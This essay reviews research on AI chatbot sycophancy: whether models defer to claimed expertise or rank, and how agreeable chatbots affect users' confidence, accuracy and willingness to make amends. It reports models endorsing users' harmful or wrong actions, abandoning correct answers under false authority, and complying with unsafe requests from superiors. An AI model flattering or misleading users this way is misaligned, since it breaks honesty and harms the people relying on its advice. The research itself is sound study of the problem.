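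Du and colleagues argue that private flattery works mainly on the user's view of himself, since no bystander is there to ridicule it. But privacy also lets the executive admit to a chatbot doubts she would hide from her board. Her plan will eventually come before the board anyway, while the shop owner may sign his lease without showing the conversation to anyone.

### What each view predicts

The three positions predict different experimental results. Sceptics can accept that sycophancy exists, as long as they deny that it usually outweighs the value of the advice.

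| Possible finding | If everyone is at risk | If powerful users are most at risk | If the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots flatter high-status users more | Not needed | Likely, through their titles or their certainty | Unlikely, because a chatbot wants nothing from them |
| Confidence rises without accuracy | Yes, for most users | Yes, especially for leaders | No, accuracy should usually rise too |
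| Users keep a plan after bad results | Yes | Yes, especially leaders | No, new facts should help them change |
| Managers lose more than other people | Not needed | Yes | No |
| Users consult fewer people | Yes | Yes, at greater cost to leaders | Possibly, but with little harm |

Researchers could test whether chatbots flatter high-status users more by sending a chatbot the same plan many times and changing only the sender's job title. They would also have to separately vary how certain the sender sounds, or they could mistake an effect of confidence for an effect of rank. If neither made any difference, flattery could still harm powerful users more because of how they respond to it, but not because they receive more of it. If titles alone produced much more flattery, sceptics would have to explain why a chatbot flatters senior people more when it has nothing to gain from their favours.

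People who have learned something useful should become more confident, so greater confidence would be harmful only if their accuracy stayed the same or fell. Researchers can measure the effect of flattery by comparing an agreeable chatbot with a blunt one, but to find out whether people are better off using the agreeable chatbot, they need to compare it with no chatbot. It could be worse than a blunt one and still be better than nothing. If people who used ordinary chatbots became more accurate across a wide range of decisions, that would count against the view that everyone is at risk. If they became surer and less accurate than people who had no advice, that would count against the sceptics.

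Persistence with a failing plan is closest to what Park and colleagues studied, and an experiment with a single decision can't test it. Participants would have to choose a plan, see it fail and then decide whether to keep it, ideally with their own money at stake. Their situation should resemble the shop owner's a year after he opened his second shop. If users of an agreeable chatbot abandoned failing plans as readily as people without one, the main finding about executives would not have carried over, whatever effect the chatbot had on their self-esteem. If they kept those plans longer, sceptics could not dismiss the comparison just because a chatbot has no career.

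A test of whether managers lose more accuracy than other people must give both groups the same advice on the same problem. It should also record how much flattery each person already gets at work, since people who are already heavily flattered may respond less to more of it, which could hide an effect of power. The claim that powerful people are more susceptible would be weaker if managers changed their judgement no more than others did, and weaker still if the most flattered managers changed least. Neither result would count against the claim that powerful people's mistakes do more harm. If only managers lost accuracy, it would be hard to maintain that AI exposes everyone to the problem leaders have with flattery.

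It takes longer to establish whether people consult fewer humans, because habits change slowly. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) gives one reason they might. Counting conversations is not enough, because it also matters whom people stop consulting. The shop owner would lose little if he stopped asking friends who always said yes, but he could lose more if he stopped asking his accountant. If chatbot users took the objections they had read to other people and asked better questions, that would be evidence against both predictions of harm. The sceptics' view would be weakened if users dropped the advisers who disagreed with them and then made mistakes those advisers would have caught.

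## Whether AI flatters the powerful more

Chief executives with high social standing attracted more flattery than others, and the people around them had something to gain from it. A chatbot has no such motive, but it might have picked up the habit because it learned to write from text by people who defer to their superiors. Researchers have tested whether models defer to status by attaching different levels of expertise or rank to the same opinion and counting how often the models went along with it.

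### When the user claims to be an expert

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven small open models multiple-choice questions on 57 academic subjects. Before each question, the user suggested a wrong answer, as in "I believe the right answer is B". In some prompts the user also claimed to be a beginner, an intermediate or an expert, such as "a professor in computer science".

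The user's opinion alone led the models to choose the wrong answer 63.7% of the time on average, and 95.1% of the time in the most compliant model. Random guessing would have produced 25%. Claiming expertise changed the rate by no more than 4.4 points in any model. Wang and colleagues also found that claims to be a beginner and claims to be an expert produced largely overlapping patterns in the models' internal activity, so the claimed level of expertise seems to have had little effect inside them.

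These models were far smaller than the ones executives use. At least one of them, Pythia, was not trained as a chat assistant, so its agreement may have been closer to copying than to flattery. A professor has knowledge but not necessarily power, and the experiment did not include a user who could hire or fire anyone.

### Experts other than the user

Expertise can matter a great deal when it belongs to someone other than the user. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, gave three small open models questions from American medical licensing exams. After the answer options, they added a hint that someone "thinks the answer is B", or another wrong option. That person was a first-year medical student, a third-year student, a chief resident or a board-certified physician.

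On questions the models had answered correctly without a hint, accuracy fell to 15% in Llama 3.1, 29% in Qwen3 and 34% in Gemma 2 when a physician endorsed the wrong answer. The same hint from a first-year student had almost no effect.

This seems to contradict Wang and colleagues' result, but Joswin and colleagues point out that their hint came after the question, while the earlier study put the opinion first. The physician was also a third party, while the professor was the user.

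Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, directly compared how users and other sources influence models' answers. They asked eight models trivia questions and added a note that a "verified source" gave a particular wrong answer. In every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, the note overturned between 45% and 88% of previously correct answers. Most of the models switched to the wrong answer less often when it came from a user who claimed to be a domain expert.

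That user was only "pretty sure", so the wording may explain some of the difference. But in a stricter version, the researchers quoted the same claim each time and changed only the description of the speaker. Three open models complied more often with "a verified expert source" than with "the user", by 20, 34 and 50 percentage points.

Kumar and Chopra also found signs that the two kinds of compliance work differently inside a model. They identified one pattern of internal activity associated with a source's endorsement and another associated with a user's. Removing the source pattern reduced compliance with false sources by 64 to 78 points in those three models, while removing the user pattern reduced it by at most 11 points. A developer could therefore train a model not to defer to its users and still leave it prone to accepting false claims in documents.

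Following an expert is often sensible, which makes these results hard to read as flattery. Suppose a model answers 60% of medical questions correctly, a physician 80% and a first-year student 30%. Suppose also that their errors are independent and spread evenly over the three wrong options. The model favours C and the physician says B. The odds of B against C are then

(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.2) = 8/3

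so the model should switch. If the student says B, the odds are (0.4 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.7) = 2/7, and it should stay with C. The percentages are invented, apart from the model's, which is roughly what the three models scored without hints. But they show that a model with no interest in pleasing anyone could treat physicians and students very differently.

Sensible weighing does not explain everything. One question concerned a young man with type 1 diabetes who had gone three days without insulin. Gemma 2 correctly reasoned that the bicarbonate in his urine would be low, but then chose the physician's option, in which it was high.

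For the retail executive, the documents she uploads may matter more than her title. The planning manager's report, for example, puts the number of profitable shops at 14 because he was trying to match her opinion. If she pastes it in, the chatbot may treat that number as evidence from a reliable source, and both he and the chatbot would then seem to confirm what she already thought. None of these experiments used company documents, so this is only a plausible extension of the results.

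### Rank between models

Two other studies came closer to testing rank, but in both, models interacted with other models. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (Barkett, 2026), a master's thesis at Columbia University, adapted a 1972 experiment in which American airmen judged ambiguous patterns with a partner they believed to be of higher or lower rank. Barkett had two copies of GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, rate how positive a film review was. Each copy then saw the other's rating and could revise its own.

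In a pilot, Barkett gave the copies different credentials, such as a doctorate and years of experience. The copy with weaker credentials deferred more often, but only by 6 percentage points, a difference that could easily be chance (p = .23). Barkett then called one copy the "senior expert and team leader" and the other a "junior trainee", and stated whose judgement took precedence. The junior moved towards its partner's rating in 59% of trials and the senior in 24%, a gap of 35 points. When the prompts described the two as equals, the gap was less than 2 points.

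Barkett suggests that the models were following instructions more than responding to status. Telling a model whose judgement takes precedence is close to giving it an order, while mentioning a partner's doctorate only describes the partner. But the instruction did not always determine which model deferred. When Barkett paired GPT-4.1 nano with an older model and made the older one senior, both deferred about three-quarters of the time.

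If this carries over to people, an executive who mentions her job title is giving the chatbot something like a credential, which may make little difference. Her company would take a bigger risk by giving its own assistant a standing instruction to respect senior management's decisions. The company might mean the instruction as a rule about who has authority, but the assistant could apply it to questions of fact.

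Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, found a smaller effect of rank without any such order. They had six models act out conversations between people of unequal status, such as a principal and a teacher or a chief financial officer and an accountant. One character tried to change the other's mind, and GPT-5 judged whether the attempt succeeded.

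High-status characters were more persuasive in all six models, by 1.6 to 6.4 percentage points. In Phi-3, they succeeded 24.7% of the time, compared with 18.3% for low-status characters. For GPT-5, the figures were 18.2% and 15.7%. Characters were also 2 to 3.7 points more likely to comply with an unsafe request from a superior than from a subordinate.

A model playing an accountant is supposed to behave like one, and real accountants sometimes give in to the finance chief, but a chatbot advising a finance chief isn't playing that role. The gap in persuasion was also smaller in larger models from the same family, so it may be slight in the best current ones.

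Preference training did not significantly change the effects of rank in the two model families where Vijjini and colleagues checked, which suggests that models learn deference to rank from ordinary text. But agreement with a user's stated preference rose sharply during preference training in one of the model families Parikh tested. A model may therefore have learned to please users in general without learning to favor important ones.

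These experiments give little support to the idea that a chatbot agrees more with users just because they claim high status, but they do not rule it out. Other aspects of a user's apparent identity can matter. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) cites earlier work in which models were particularly sycophantic towards Hispanic personas. The experiments on expertise and rank also measured agreement and persuasion, while *Sycophantic Praise* points out that a model can praise someone without agreeing. A chatbot might give the executive and the shop owner the same verdict on their plans but compliment the executive more.

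### Questions, statements and tags

The way users phrase a request has clearer effects than their credentials do. Kompella supported the warning to executives by citing *Ask Don't Tell*, for which Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, none with a clear answer. One asked whether al dente pasta is preferable to soft pasta. They also turned each question into ten assertions, such as a plain statement, a belief ("I believe") or a conviction ("I am convinced"), for a total of 440 prompts.

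GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered the prompts. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also graded the answers for five signs of sycophancy, including flattery and avoiding disagreement, giving each answer a total score from 0 to 15. Answers to questions scored close to zero, and answers to assertions scored about 3.6 points higher, or 24% of the scale.

Some of the gap arises because a neutral question gives the model no opinion to agree with. The differences among assertions are better evidence about confident users. In the researchers' statistical model, sycophancy was 0.86 log-odds higher for beliefs than for plain statements, but only another 0.10 higher for convictions. Dubois and colleagues describe this as sycophancy rising with certainty. But "Al dente pasta is preferable" sounds at least as certain as "I believe al dente pasta is preferable", and it drew less sycophancy. The models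 may have responded more to the sign that somebody held the opinion than to how firmly they held it.

Wang and colleagues also found that "I believe" drew more agreement than "They believe". *Ask Don't Tell* found a much smaller difference between "I" and "the user" than between questions and assertions. The UK AI Security Institute's web page on the study notes that it used artificial prompts and single exchanges, so the results might differ in longer conversations or on questions with a correct answer.

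Parikh's experiment with tag questions complicates matters further, because 103 of the 106 models agreed more often with tentative users than with confident ones. On average, the models agreed with 48% of neutral questions such as "Is Luna the better choice?", 41% of confident versions such as "Luna is the better choice, right?", and 68% of tentative versions such as "Luna is the better choice, maybe?"

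Models may agree more with "maybe?" partly because they can accept that Luna might be better without preferring it. Parikh therefore tried "I should go with Luna, maybe?", which is less open to that reading, and it still drew 21 points more agreement than the version with "right?". The open models that Parikh followed through training did not show this gap at first, but all of them did by the end.

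More confidence therefore does not always bring more agreement. Announcing a decision still does, and so did "I'm leaning toward Luna" with most of the models that resisted "right?". An executive who says "We're leaving the discount market, correct?" might get a more sceptical answer than one who says "We've decided to leave the discount market. Is that the better choice?"

### Memory and warmth

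Executives who use the same assistant every day also give it a long record of their opinions. Jain, Park and colleagues studied the effect of such records in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026). They had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, during which each student sent an average of 90 queries. They then asked five models for advice on personal conflicts described on Reddit, with and without a student's history, and measured how often the models avoided saying that the person was at fault.

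A short profile based on the history, like those that chatbots' memory features produce, raised this kind of agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT-4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference in GPT-5.1. The profiles had no effect on Llama 4 Scout, but the full conversations raised its agreement by 25%. Artificial conversations unrelated to the student also raised it by 15%, so some of the increase may come from the length of the text.

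Jain and colleagues also found that explanations of political topics reflected students' own views more when the model could infer those views from the history. GPT-4.1 Mini inferred them at least somewhat accurately for 71% of students and Claude Sonnet 4 for 45%. The retail executive's assistant could probably tell that she favours the upmarket strategy even if she phrased today's question neutrally. The shop owner's assistant could infer its user's views in the same way, so memory would expose powerful people to more flattery than others only if they used it more or revealed more of their opinions.

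Training a model to sound friendly can also make it agree more with incorrect beliefs, according to Kumar and Chopra's account of a 2026 study in *Nature* by Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Hafner and Luc Rocher. This would affect anyone who uses a warm chatbot, whatever their position.

### Whether leaders sound surer

Even a chatbot that ignored rank could flatter leaders more if their prompts sounded more confident than other people's. TechTarget gives the example of an executive who writes that her company "can't afford to fall behind." The chatbot may give her a detailed plan for catching up without discussing what falling behind means.

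Neither the article nor the experiments on model agreement offer data on how leaders write their prompts, so the idea that leaders sound surer is a conjecture. It has some indirect support. Park and colleagues found that flattered executives overrated their own judgement, and See and colleagues found that people who felt powerful were more confident in their first guesses. But confidence in a guess may not show in a prompt. Many executives are used to questioning their staff and may question a chatbot the same way. Others may have an assistant write the prompt.

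Even if leaders assert more and ask less, the effect could be modest. Suppose the executive makes assertions in 60% of her prompts and the shop owner in 40% of his. With a 3.6-point gap between assertions and questions, the answers she gets would average about 0.7 points higher than his on the 15-point scale (0.2 × 3.6). Those percentages are made up, and the gap comes from prompts about topics like pasta, so it could be larger or smaller for corporate strategy.

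Researchers could test the conjecture by collecting prompts from managers and from people without authority who face the same decision. They would then need to give each prompt to a model twice, once as written and once as a neutral question, to see how much of any difference in agreement came from the wording.

The choice of model may matter more than either rank or phrasing. *Ask Don't Tell* found that GPT-4o was considerably more sycophantic than GPT-5, and this difference was much larger than the one between beliefs and convictions. When other researchers gave several models flawed instructions from a manager about strategic, tactical and operational business decisions, some models challenged the false assumptions, while others tended to comply. An executive and a shop owner who used the same model might therefore get more similar treatment than two executives who used different ones.

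## Whether AI agreement harms ordinary users' judgement

A chatbot that treats users the same regardless of rank could still mislead the executive and the shop owner equally. Experiments on ordinary users have had mixed results. In some, agreeable chatbots made people surer that they were right in a quarrel, more extreme in their politics or more confident in a wrong answer. But in the experiment covering the widest range of decisions, people who talked to an agreeable chatbot gave more accurate answers than people who talked to nobody.

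### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 3,027 requests for personal advice that Reddit users or advice columnists had already answered. They then calculated how often each model endorsed what the user had done or planned to do:

endorsement rate = endorsing answers / (endorsing answers + disapproving answers)

This rate excludes answers that took no clear side, which were the majority. That left only 885 answers for the median model. Including the excluded answers did not change the pattern.

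Human advisers endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, while the models did so about 87% of the time on average, more than twice as often. The models' rates were between 38 and 55 percentage points above the human rate, with an average gap of 48 points. The paper's summary says that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* treats this as a relative increase, which would put the models' rate at about 58%, but the paper's chart shows percentage points, as The Decoder explains.

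The 49 is probably the rounded average of three results. The first is the 48 from the requests for advice. The second comes from 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with those writers 51% of the time. The third comes from 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, and the models endorsed the acts 47% of the time. The paper gives no human rate for the harmful acts, so the average isn't strictly a comparison with people.

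Cheng's team replied to Shaoshuai Meng's letter in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, agreeing that any single human standard of comparison is imperfect because people use chatbots as advisers, editors and assistants, and expect different amounts of agreement from each. The team chose people with no stake in the conflict as its standard because many users expect a neutral opinion from AI.

### Quarrels and politics

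Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States to find out how such answers affect people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with one of two versions of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had told one version to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified.

People who talked to the agreeable version rated themselves about one point (25%) more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point (10%) less willing to apologise, put things right or change their own behaviour. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a single reply. Agreement raised their sense of being in the right by 43% and 62%, and lowered their willingness to make amends by 21% and 28%. When participants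 wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement.

Participants rated the agreeable replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would come back for similar advice. The replies had more influence on people who thought the adviser was objective, and about the same influence whether people believed a human or an AI had written them.

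The models' wording may help explain why users find them objective. In one example from Stanford (2026), a user had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model approved of this without saying "you were right", replying that the actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship.

These experiments compared agreement with criticism, so a gap of one point could mean that agreement raised people's opinion of their own conduct, that criticism lowered it, or both. The researchers did not test a neutral chatbot, explaining that people often took neutral replies as approval.

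Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Hafner and colleagues did use a neutral chatbot in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, with a second model removing approving language from the first model's answers. In an experiment with 1,099 people, those who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic chatbot blamed the other person no more than those who used the neutral one, and considered the other person's point of view just as much. Some of the gap in Cheng's experiments may therefore have come from the critical chatbot. The two results don't strictly conflict, though, because someone can feel more in the right without blaming the other person more.

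*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) offers a cleaner comparison, using political opinions in three experiments with 3,285 people. In the first, which Hedrih (2026) describes in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o, most of them about gun control. One group's chatbot was told to affirm their views, another's was told to question them, and a third group's had no special instructions. A fourth group talked to the chatbot about cats and dogs, which showed how much opinions shift without a political conversation.

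Brief conversations with affirming chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, while questioning chatbots had the opposite effect. People saw the affirming chatbots as unbiased and the questioning ones as highly biased. However, John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* reports that standard models had no effect on attitudes in Rathje's study.

Rathje's third experiment separated the effects of facts and validation. Some chatbots gave people facts that supported or opposed their views, while others only validated or disagreed with them. One-sided facts accounted for most of the change in people's views, while validation accounted for how much they enjoyed the conversation. The shop owner may like hearing that he has a gift for business, but a list of second shops that succeeded would probably do more to persuade him to sign the lease.

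Affirming chatbots also led people to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. This resembles the link Park and colleagues found between flattery and executives' self-enhancement. But the effect may not last or build up. Ibrahim and colleagues had people talk to a chatbot 12 times over three weeks, and those with the sycophantic version did not rate themselves significantly further above average than those with the neutral one. The difference was 0.06 standard deviations, and chance alone would produce one that large about a quarter of the time.

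### Finding a hidden rule

Quarrels and political arguments rarely have a correct answer, so these experiments can't easily show whether people became more wrong. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, gave 557 people a puzzle with a correct answer. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them. The rule was only that all three numbers were even, though a natural guess is "even numbers that go up by 2". They stated a guess and how sure of it they were, saw another set of numbers from a chatbot running GPT-5.1, and guessed again, for three rounds in all.

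What people can learn from this depends on how the chatbot picks its examples. Suppose that a participant knows the numbers run from 2 to 20, and thinks "up by 2" and "any even numbers" are equally likely. Only 8 sets of three go up by 2, while 1,000 sets contain any three even numbers (10 × 10 × 10). The chatbot shows her 8-10-12. If she assumes that it chose at random from all the sets that fit the rule, her odds in favour of "up by 2" become

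(1/8) / (1/1000) = 125 to 1

A second example of the same kind raises the odds above 15,000 to 1. But if the chatbot chose 8-10-12 because she had guessed "up by 2", it would have shown her that set whichever rule was true, so she has learned nothing from it. A random set such as 14-4-18 would have proved her wrong at once.

Batista and Griffiths prove a more general result. They imagine people who reason perfectly but don't realise that the chatbot fits its examples to their guesses. These people also guess each rule as often as they believe in it. If d₀ is what they have already seen and d₁ is the chatbot's next example, then for any rule h

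average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀)

Averaged over many people, belief in the true rule doesn't change, but each person becomes surer of whatever rule they guessed. Nobody in this proof wants to be flattered, so an agreeable chatbot can mislead even someone who doesn't want praise.

The experiment compared several ways of choosing the examples:

| How the chatbot chose examples | Participants who found the rule | Change in confidence (on a 100-point scale) |
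|---|---|---|
| At random from sets of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who used the ordinary chatbot found the rule a fifth as often as those who saw random examples, and they became more confident. This is good evidence of overconfidence, because nearly all of them were wrong. The case against examples that fit the guess is weaker than it looks in the table, because the difference between 8.4% and 14.1% could be due to chance (p = .14).

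Friendliness doesn't seem to have been the problem either. Another group's chatbot had instructions to praise participants' thinking, but no instructions about examples, and 11.8% of that group found the rule.

About 16% of the people given random examples dropped out before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose examples fitted their guesses. If the dropouts were the people who were stuck, the 29.5% success rate is too high, but counting them all as failures would still leave it at roughly 25%.

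A bigger limitation is that participants got evidence only from the chatbot and couldn't test numbers of their own, whereas the shop owner could stand outside the empty shop for an afternoon and count the people walking past.

### Thirty decisions, with and without a chatbot

The puzzle experiment had no group that worked without a chatbot, but Conlon and Schwardmann included one and got a very different result. In March 2026, they gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each, drawn from a set of 30. Some had a correct answer, such as estimating a tax bill. Others depended on taste or conscience, such as how much to invest in a stock fund or give to a stranger. Most decisions had real money at stake.

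Participants first said which way they were leaning. Each participant then made some decisions without advice and others after talking for about three minutes with a chatbot. For some of these the chatbot was an ordinary one, and for the rest it had an extra instruction to help participants feel confident in their leaning.

The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic. It gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and it tended to flatter users in all 30 tasks. Even so, people moved away from their initial leanings. The researchers measured this with the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions:

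gap = average choice of those leaning up − average choice of those leaning down

Without a chatbot, the gap was 1.03 standard deviations. The ordinary chatbot narrowed it by 0.22, or about a fifth, with both sides moving by similar amounts. The gap shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks, but the change was statistically significant in only 10. It grew noticeably in only one task, where people said how much they would pay for two bags of coffee, and that result was borderline.

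Moving towards the middle isn't always an improvement. If a shop owner rightly doubts that a second shop would make money, and a chatbot makes him less doubtful, he has become more moderate but is worse off. The tasks with correct answers are therefore better evidence. The ordinary chatbot reduced people's errors on those tasks by a modest 0.12 standard deviations, but several of them were arithmetic or probability problems, which a chatbot can solve in a way that it can't work out whether customers will come to a second shop.

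The more sycophantic chatbot removed most of the benefit. Supporting arguments made up 77% of its arguments, compared with 62% for the ordinary chatbot. People who used it ended up about as far apart as people who had no chat; the difference was 0.03 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. So even this much sycophancy did not push people further towards their initial leanings than they would have gone alone. The balance of arguments predicted the effect better than flattery did, which fits Rathje's finding about facts and validation.

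Only 6 of the 249 experts surveyed predicted both that the ordinary chatbot would bring people closer together and that sycophancy would work against this. Most of the others who expected people to move closer together thought sycophancy would backfire, perhaps because people would see through it. If it had backfired, the more sycophantic chatbot would have narrowed the gap more, but it narrowed it less.

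Conlon and Schwardmann also considered whether the gap shrank simply because people spent longer thinking, but it did not shrink more in tasks where people took more time. Besides mentioning things that people had overlooked, the chatbot may have helped by clearing up misunderstandings of the instructions. The gap shrank by 0.36 standard deviations when people had got a question about the instructions wrong and by 0.19 when they had not, though that difference could be due to chance.

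### When greater confidence is justified

The ordinary chatbot also made people more certain of their choices. Whether that is a bad sign depends on how much more accurate they became, because overconfidence is the amount by which confidence exceeds accuracy:

overconfidence = average confidence − share of answers that are correct

Suppose three groups of shop owners each predict whether a new shop will make a profit. One group has no advice, one uses an ordinary chatbot and one uses a more sycophantic chatbot. The numbers are invented:

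| Advice | Average confidence | Correct predictions | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| Ordinary chatbot | 80% | 72% | 8 points |
| More sycophantic chatbot | 85% | 65% | 20 points |

Both chatbots made the owners more confident and more accurate, but only the sycophantic one made them more overconfident. Measuring confidence alone would have made both chatbots look harmful.

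In Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks with correct answers, the ordinary chatbot raised users' certainty by 0.14 standard deviations and reduced their errors. The more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty by more and reduced errors by less, although the difference in errors was not always significant. The extra agreement seems to have given people unwarranted confidence. But Conlon and Schwardmann measured errors by their size and certainty as a probability, so we can't compare the two results directly to tell whether users of the ordinary chatbot ended up too confident or not confident enough.

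On tasks without correct answers, certainty rose by 0.12 standard deviations. The researchers take this as a sign that people found the chatbot informative. That is possible, but people who had merely been told they were right would also report more certainty.

Cheng's experiments have a similar gap. Nobody knows who was at fault in the conflicts participants described from their own lives. In the imagined conflicts, Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong, so participants who felt more in the right were mistaken if those users were correct.

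### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments differ in so many ways that their results are less contradictory than they look.

| Setting | Agreeable chatbot | Comparison | Effect of the agreeable chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal conflicts | Told that the user was justified | Chatbot told that the user was not justified | People felt more in the right and were less willing to make amends |
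| Political opinions | Told to affirm the user's views | Conversation about pets, or a chatbot that questioned the user | Views became more extreme and more certain |
| Hidden number rule | No special instructions | Random examples | People became surer and found the rule less often |
| Thirty decisions | No special instructions | No chatbot | People became surer and more accurate, and opposite sides moved closer |

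The findings conflict partly because the studies used different comparison groups. Cheng's experiments show that criticism and agreement lead people to different conclusions, but they can't show whether the agreeable chatbot was worse than no advice. The number puzzle has the same limitation because its comparison was with random examples, which are an unusually good source of evidence. The 30 decisions allow a direct comparison with no advice, but not with a deliberately critical chatbot.

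Special instructions to the chatbots don't seem to explain all of these effects. They mattered in the political experiments, where only chatbots instructed to agree or disagree changed people's attitudes. But Cheng and colleagues checked that their agreeable chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models did at the time, so its agreeableness was not exaggerated. In the number puzzle, the ordinary chatbot did as badly as the one instructed to confirm people's guesses.

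The chatbot's ability to add to what the user already knows probably matters more. In a personal conflict, it has only the user's side of the story. The agreeable version in the live chats suggested considering the other person's perspective in fewer than 10% of its messages, according to Cheng and colleagues' earlier preprint. In the 30 decisions, the chatbot had information about the problem and could raise points that the user had missed. In the number puzzle, by contrast, the ordinary chatbot could have shown people more revealing examples than it did. An agreeable chatbot may therefore help mainly when it adds something new.

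This explanation fits the results, but it was proposed after them, and none of these experiments tested it by varying how much the chatbot knew. A simpler explanation is that AI harms judgement in moral matters and helps it elsewhere. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral and other tasks, but giving a small sum to a stranger is not much like a quarrel with a sister. They accept that sycophancy may do more harm when a decision involves someone's identity or ego.

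Attitudes may also be easier to shift than choices. A participant risks nothing by saying in a survey that she is completely certain about gun control, but she may have to back a claim of certainty about an investment with money. This can't be the whole explanation, because participants in the number puzzle were overconfident about a question of fact.

The shop owner's decision shares something with all of these. A chatbot can draw on plenty of information about seasonal trade, so it could warn him about December. But its only information about the new street is his description. He is also probably prouder of his plan than the participants were of their guesses about number rules.

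### Whether users want more flattery

If users preferred ever more agreement, developers might supply it, and the benefit in the 30 decisions could disappear. To see how close current models were to that point, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. All gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. About 65% were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and none was as sycophantic as the version with extra instructions.

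The researchers found no clear upward trend since 2024. At the rate they estimated, which could be due to chance, models would need about ten years to reach the level of the more sycophantic chatbot. This comparison covers only a model's first reply, but sycophancy can build up over a conversation. About a quarter of replies contained no identifiable arguments on either side. The researchers counted these as balanced too, which makes all the models look more alike.

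Participants also rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful than the ordinary one on a five-point scale, and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, a difference of borderline significance. They asked for AI help more often on problems that were complex or had correct answers, and less often on moral ones.

That seems to contradict studies in which people preferred agreement. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. They said it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

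Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, help reconcile these results by comparing an ordinary chatbot with an objective version and two sycophantic ones. They had 200 people discuss policies such as a four-day working week, and another 198 get feedback on emails they had written. Users found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the ordinary one, but rated the sycophantic versions no higher than the ordinary one.

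Users therefore seem to want about as much agreement as they already get, which gives developers little reason to make chatbots more flattering. But even that level of agreement reduces accuracy. When Naveed and Fain repeatedly challenged the versions on factual questions, the objective one was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary one 59.6% and the most sycophantic one 8.7%.

Which version people used made no significant difference to how often they changed their opinions or how good their final emails were. But only about 50 people used each version for each task, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. People who used the objective version were more likely to lose confidence in their opinions than those who used the ordinary one. It is unclear whether that loss of confidence was justified, because the policy questions had no correct answer.

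### Longer use and failing plans

The three-week study is the best evidence on whether harm builds up. Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. The chatbot conversations were about questionable choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where agreement could do damage. People with the sycophantic chatbot were more inclined to follow its advice, but they were no more certain of their views than people with the neutral one, and their certainty did not grow over the three weeks. The study also found no difference in intellectual humility.

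The chatbots in that study had no memory of earlier conversations. The shop owner's chatbot may remember that he has wanted a second shop since spring, and memory tends to make models more agreeable.

None of these experiments tested whether AI agreement makes people keep a failing plan, as flattery seemed to do with chief executives. In the experiment with 30 decisions, participants made each choice only once, after a chat of about three minutes.

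The number puzzle comes closest, because participants received new evidence after guessing. When random examples contradicted their guesses, their confidence fell by an average of 57 points out of 100. But they had held those guesses for only a few minutes and had nothing invested in them. The shop owner, a year after opening his second shop, has a lease, a loan and a family who heard him promise that it would work. If he asks his chatbot for examples of shops that recovered from a bad first year, it can give him several true ones without mentioning how many closed.

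## Whether powerful users are harmed more

The retail executive can ask a chatbot for reassurance about 200 shops, while the shop owner asks about one. People who think flattery could harm the executive more may mean that it sways powerful users more easily, that other people catch their errors less often, or that their errors do more damage. These claims need different evidence, and the last needs hardly any because a bad decision about 200 shops can plainly do more damage than a bad decision about one.

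### Separating susceptibility from stakes

A simple formula combines the claims:

average loss = share of decisions tipped the wrong way × share of those errors that nobody catches × cost of an error

Suppose a chatbot's advice leads to the wrong choice in 10% of decisions, other people catch half of those errors in time, and an uncaught error loses all the money at stake. A shop owner making a $2,000 decision then loses $100 on average (0.10 × 0.5 × $2,000), and an executive making a $200 million decision loses $10 million. The executive is no vainer or worse advised than the shop owner, and her loss is larger only because she is deciding about more money.

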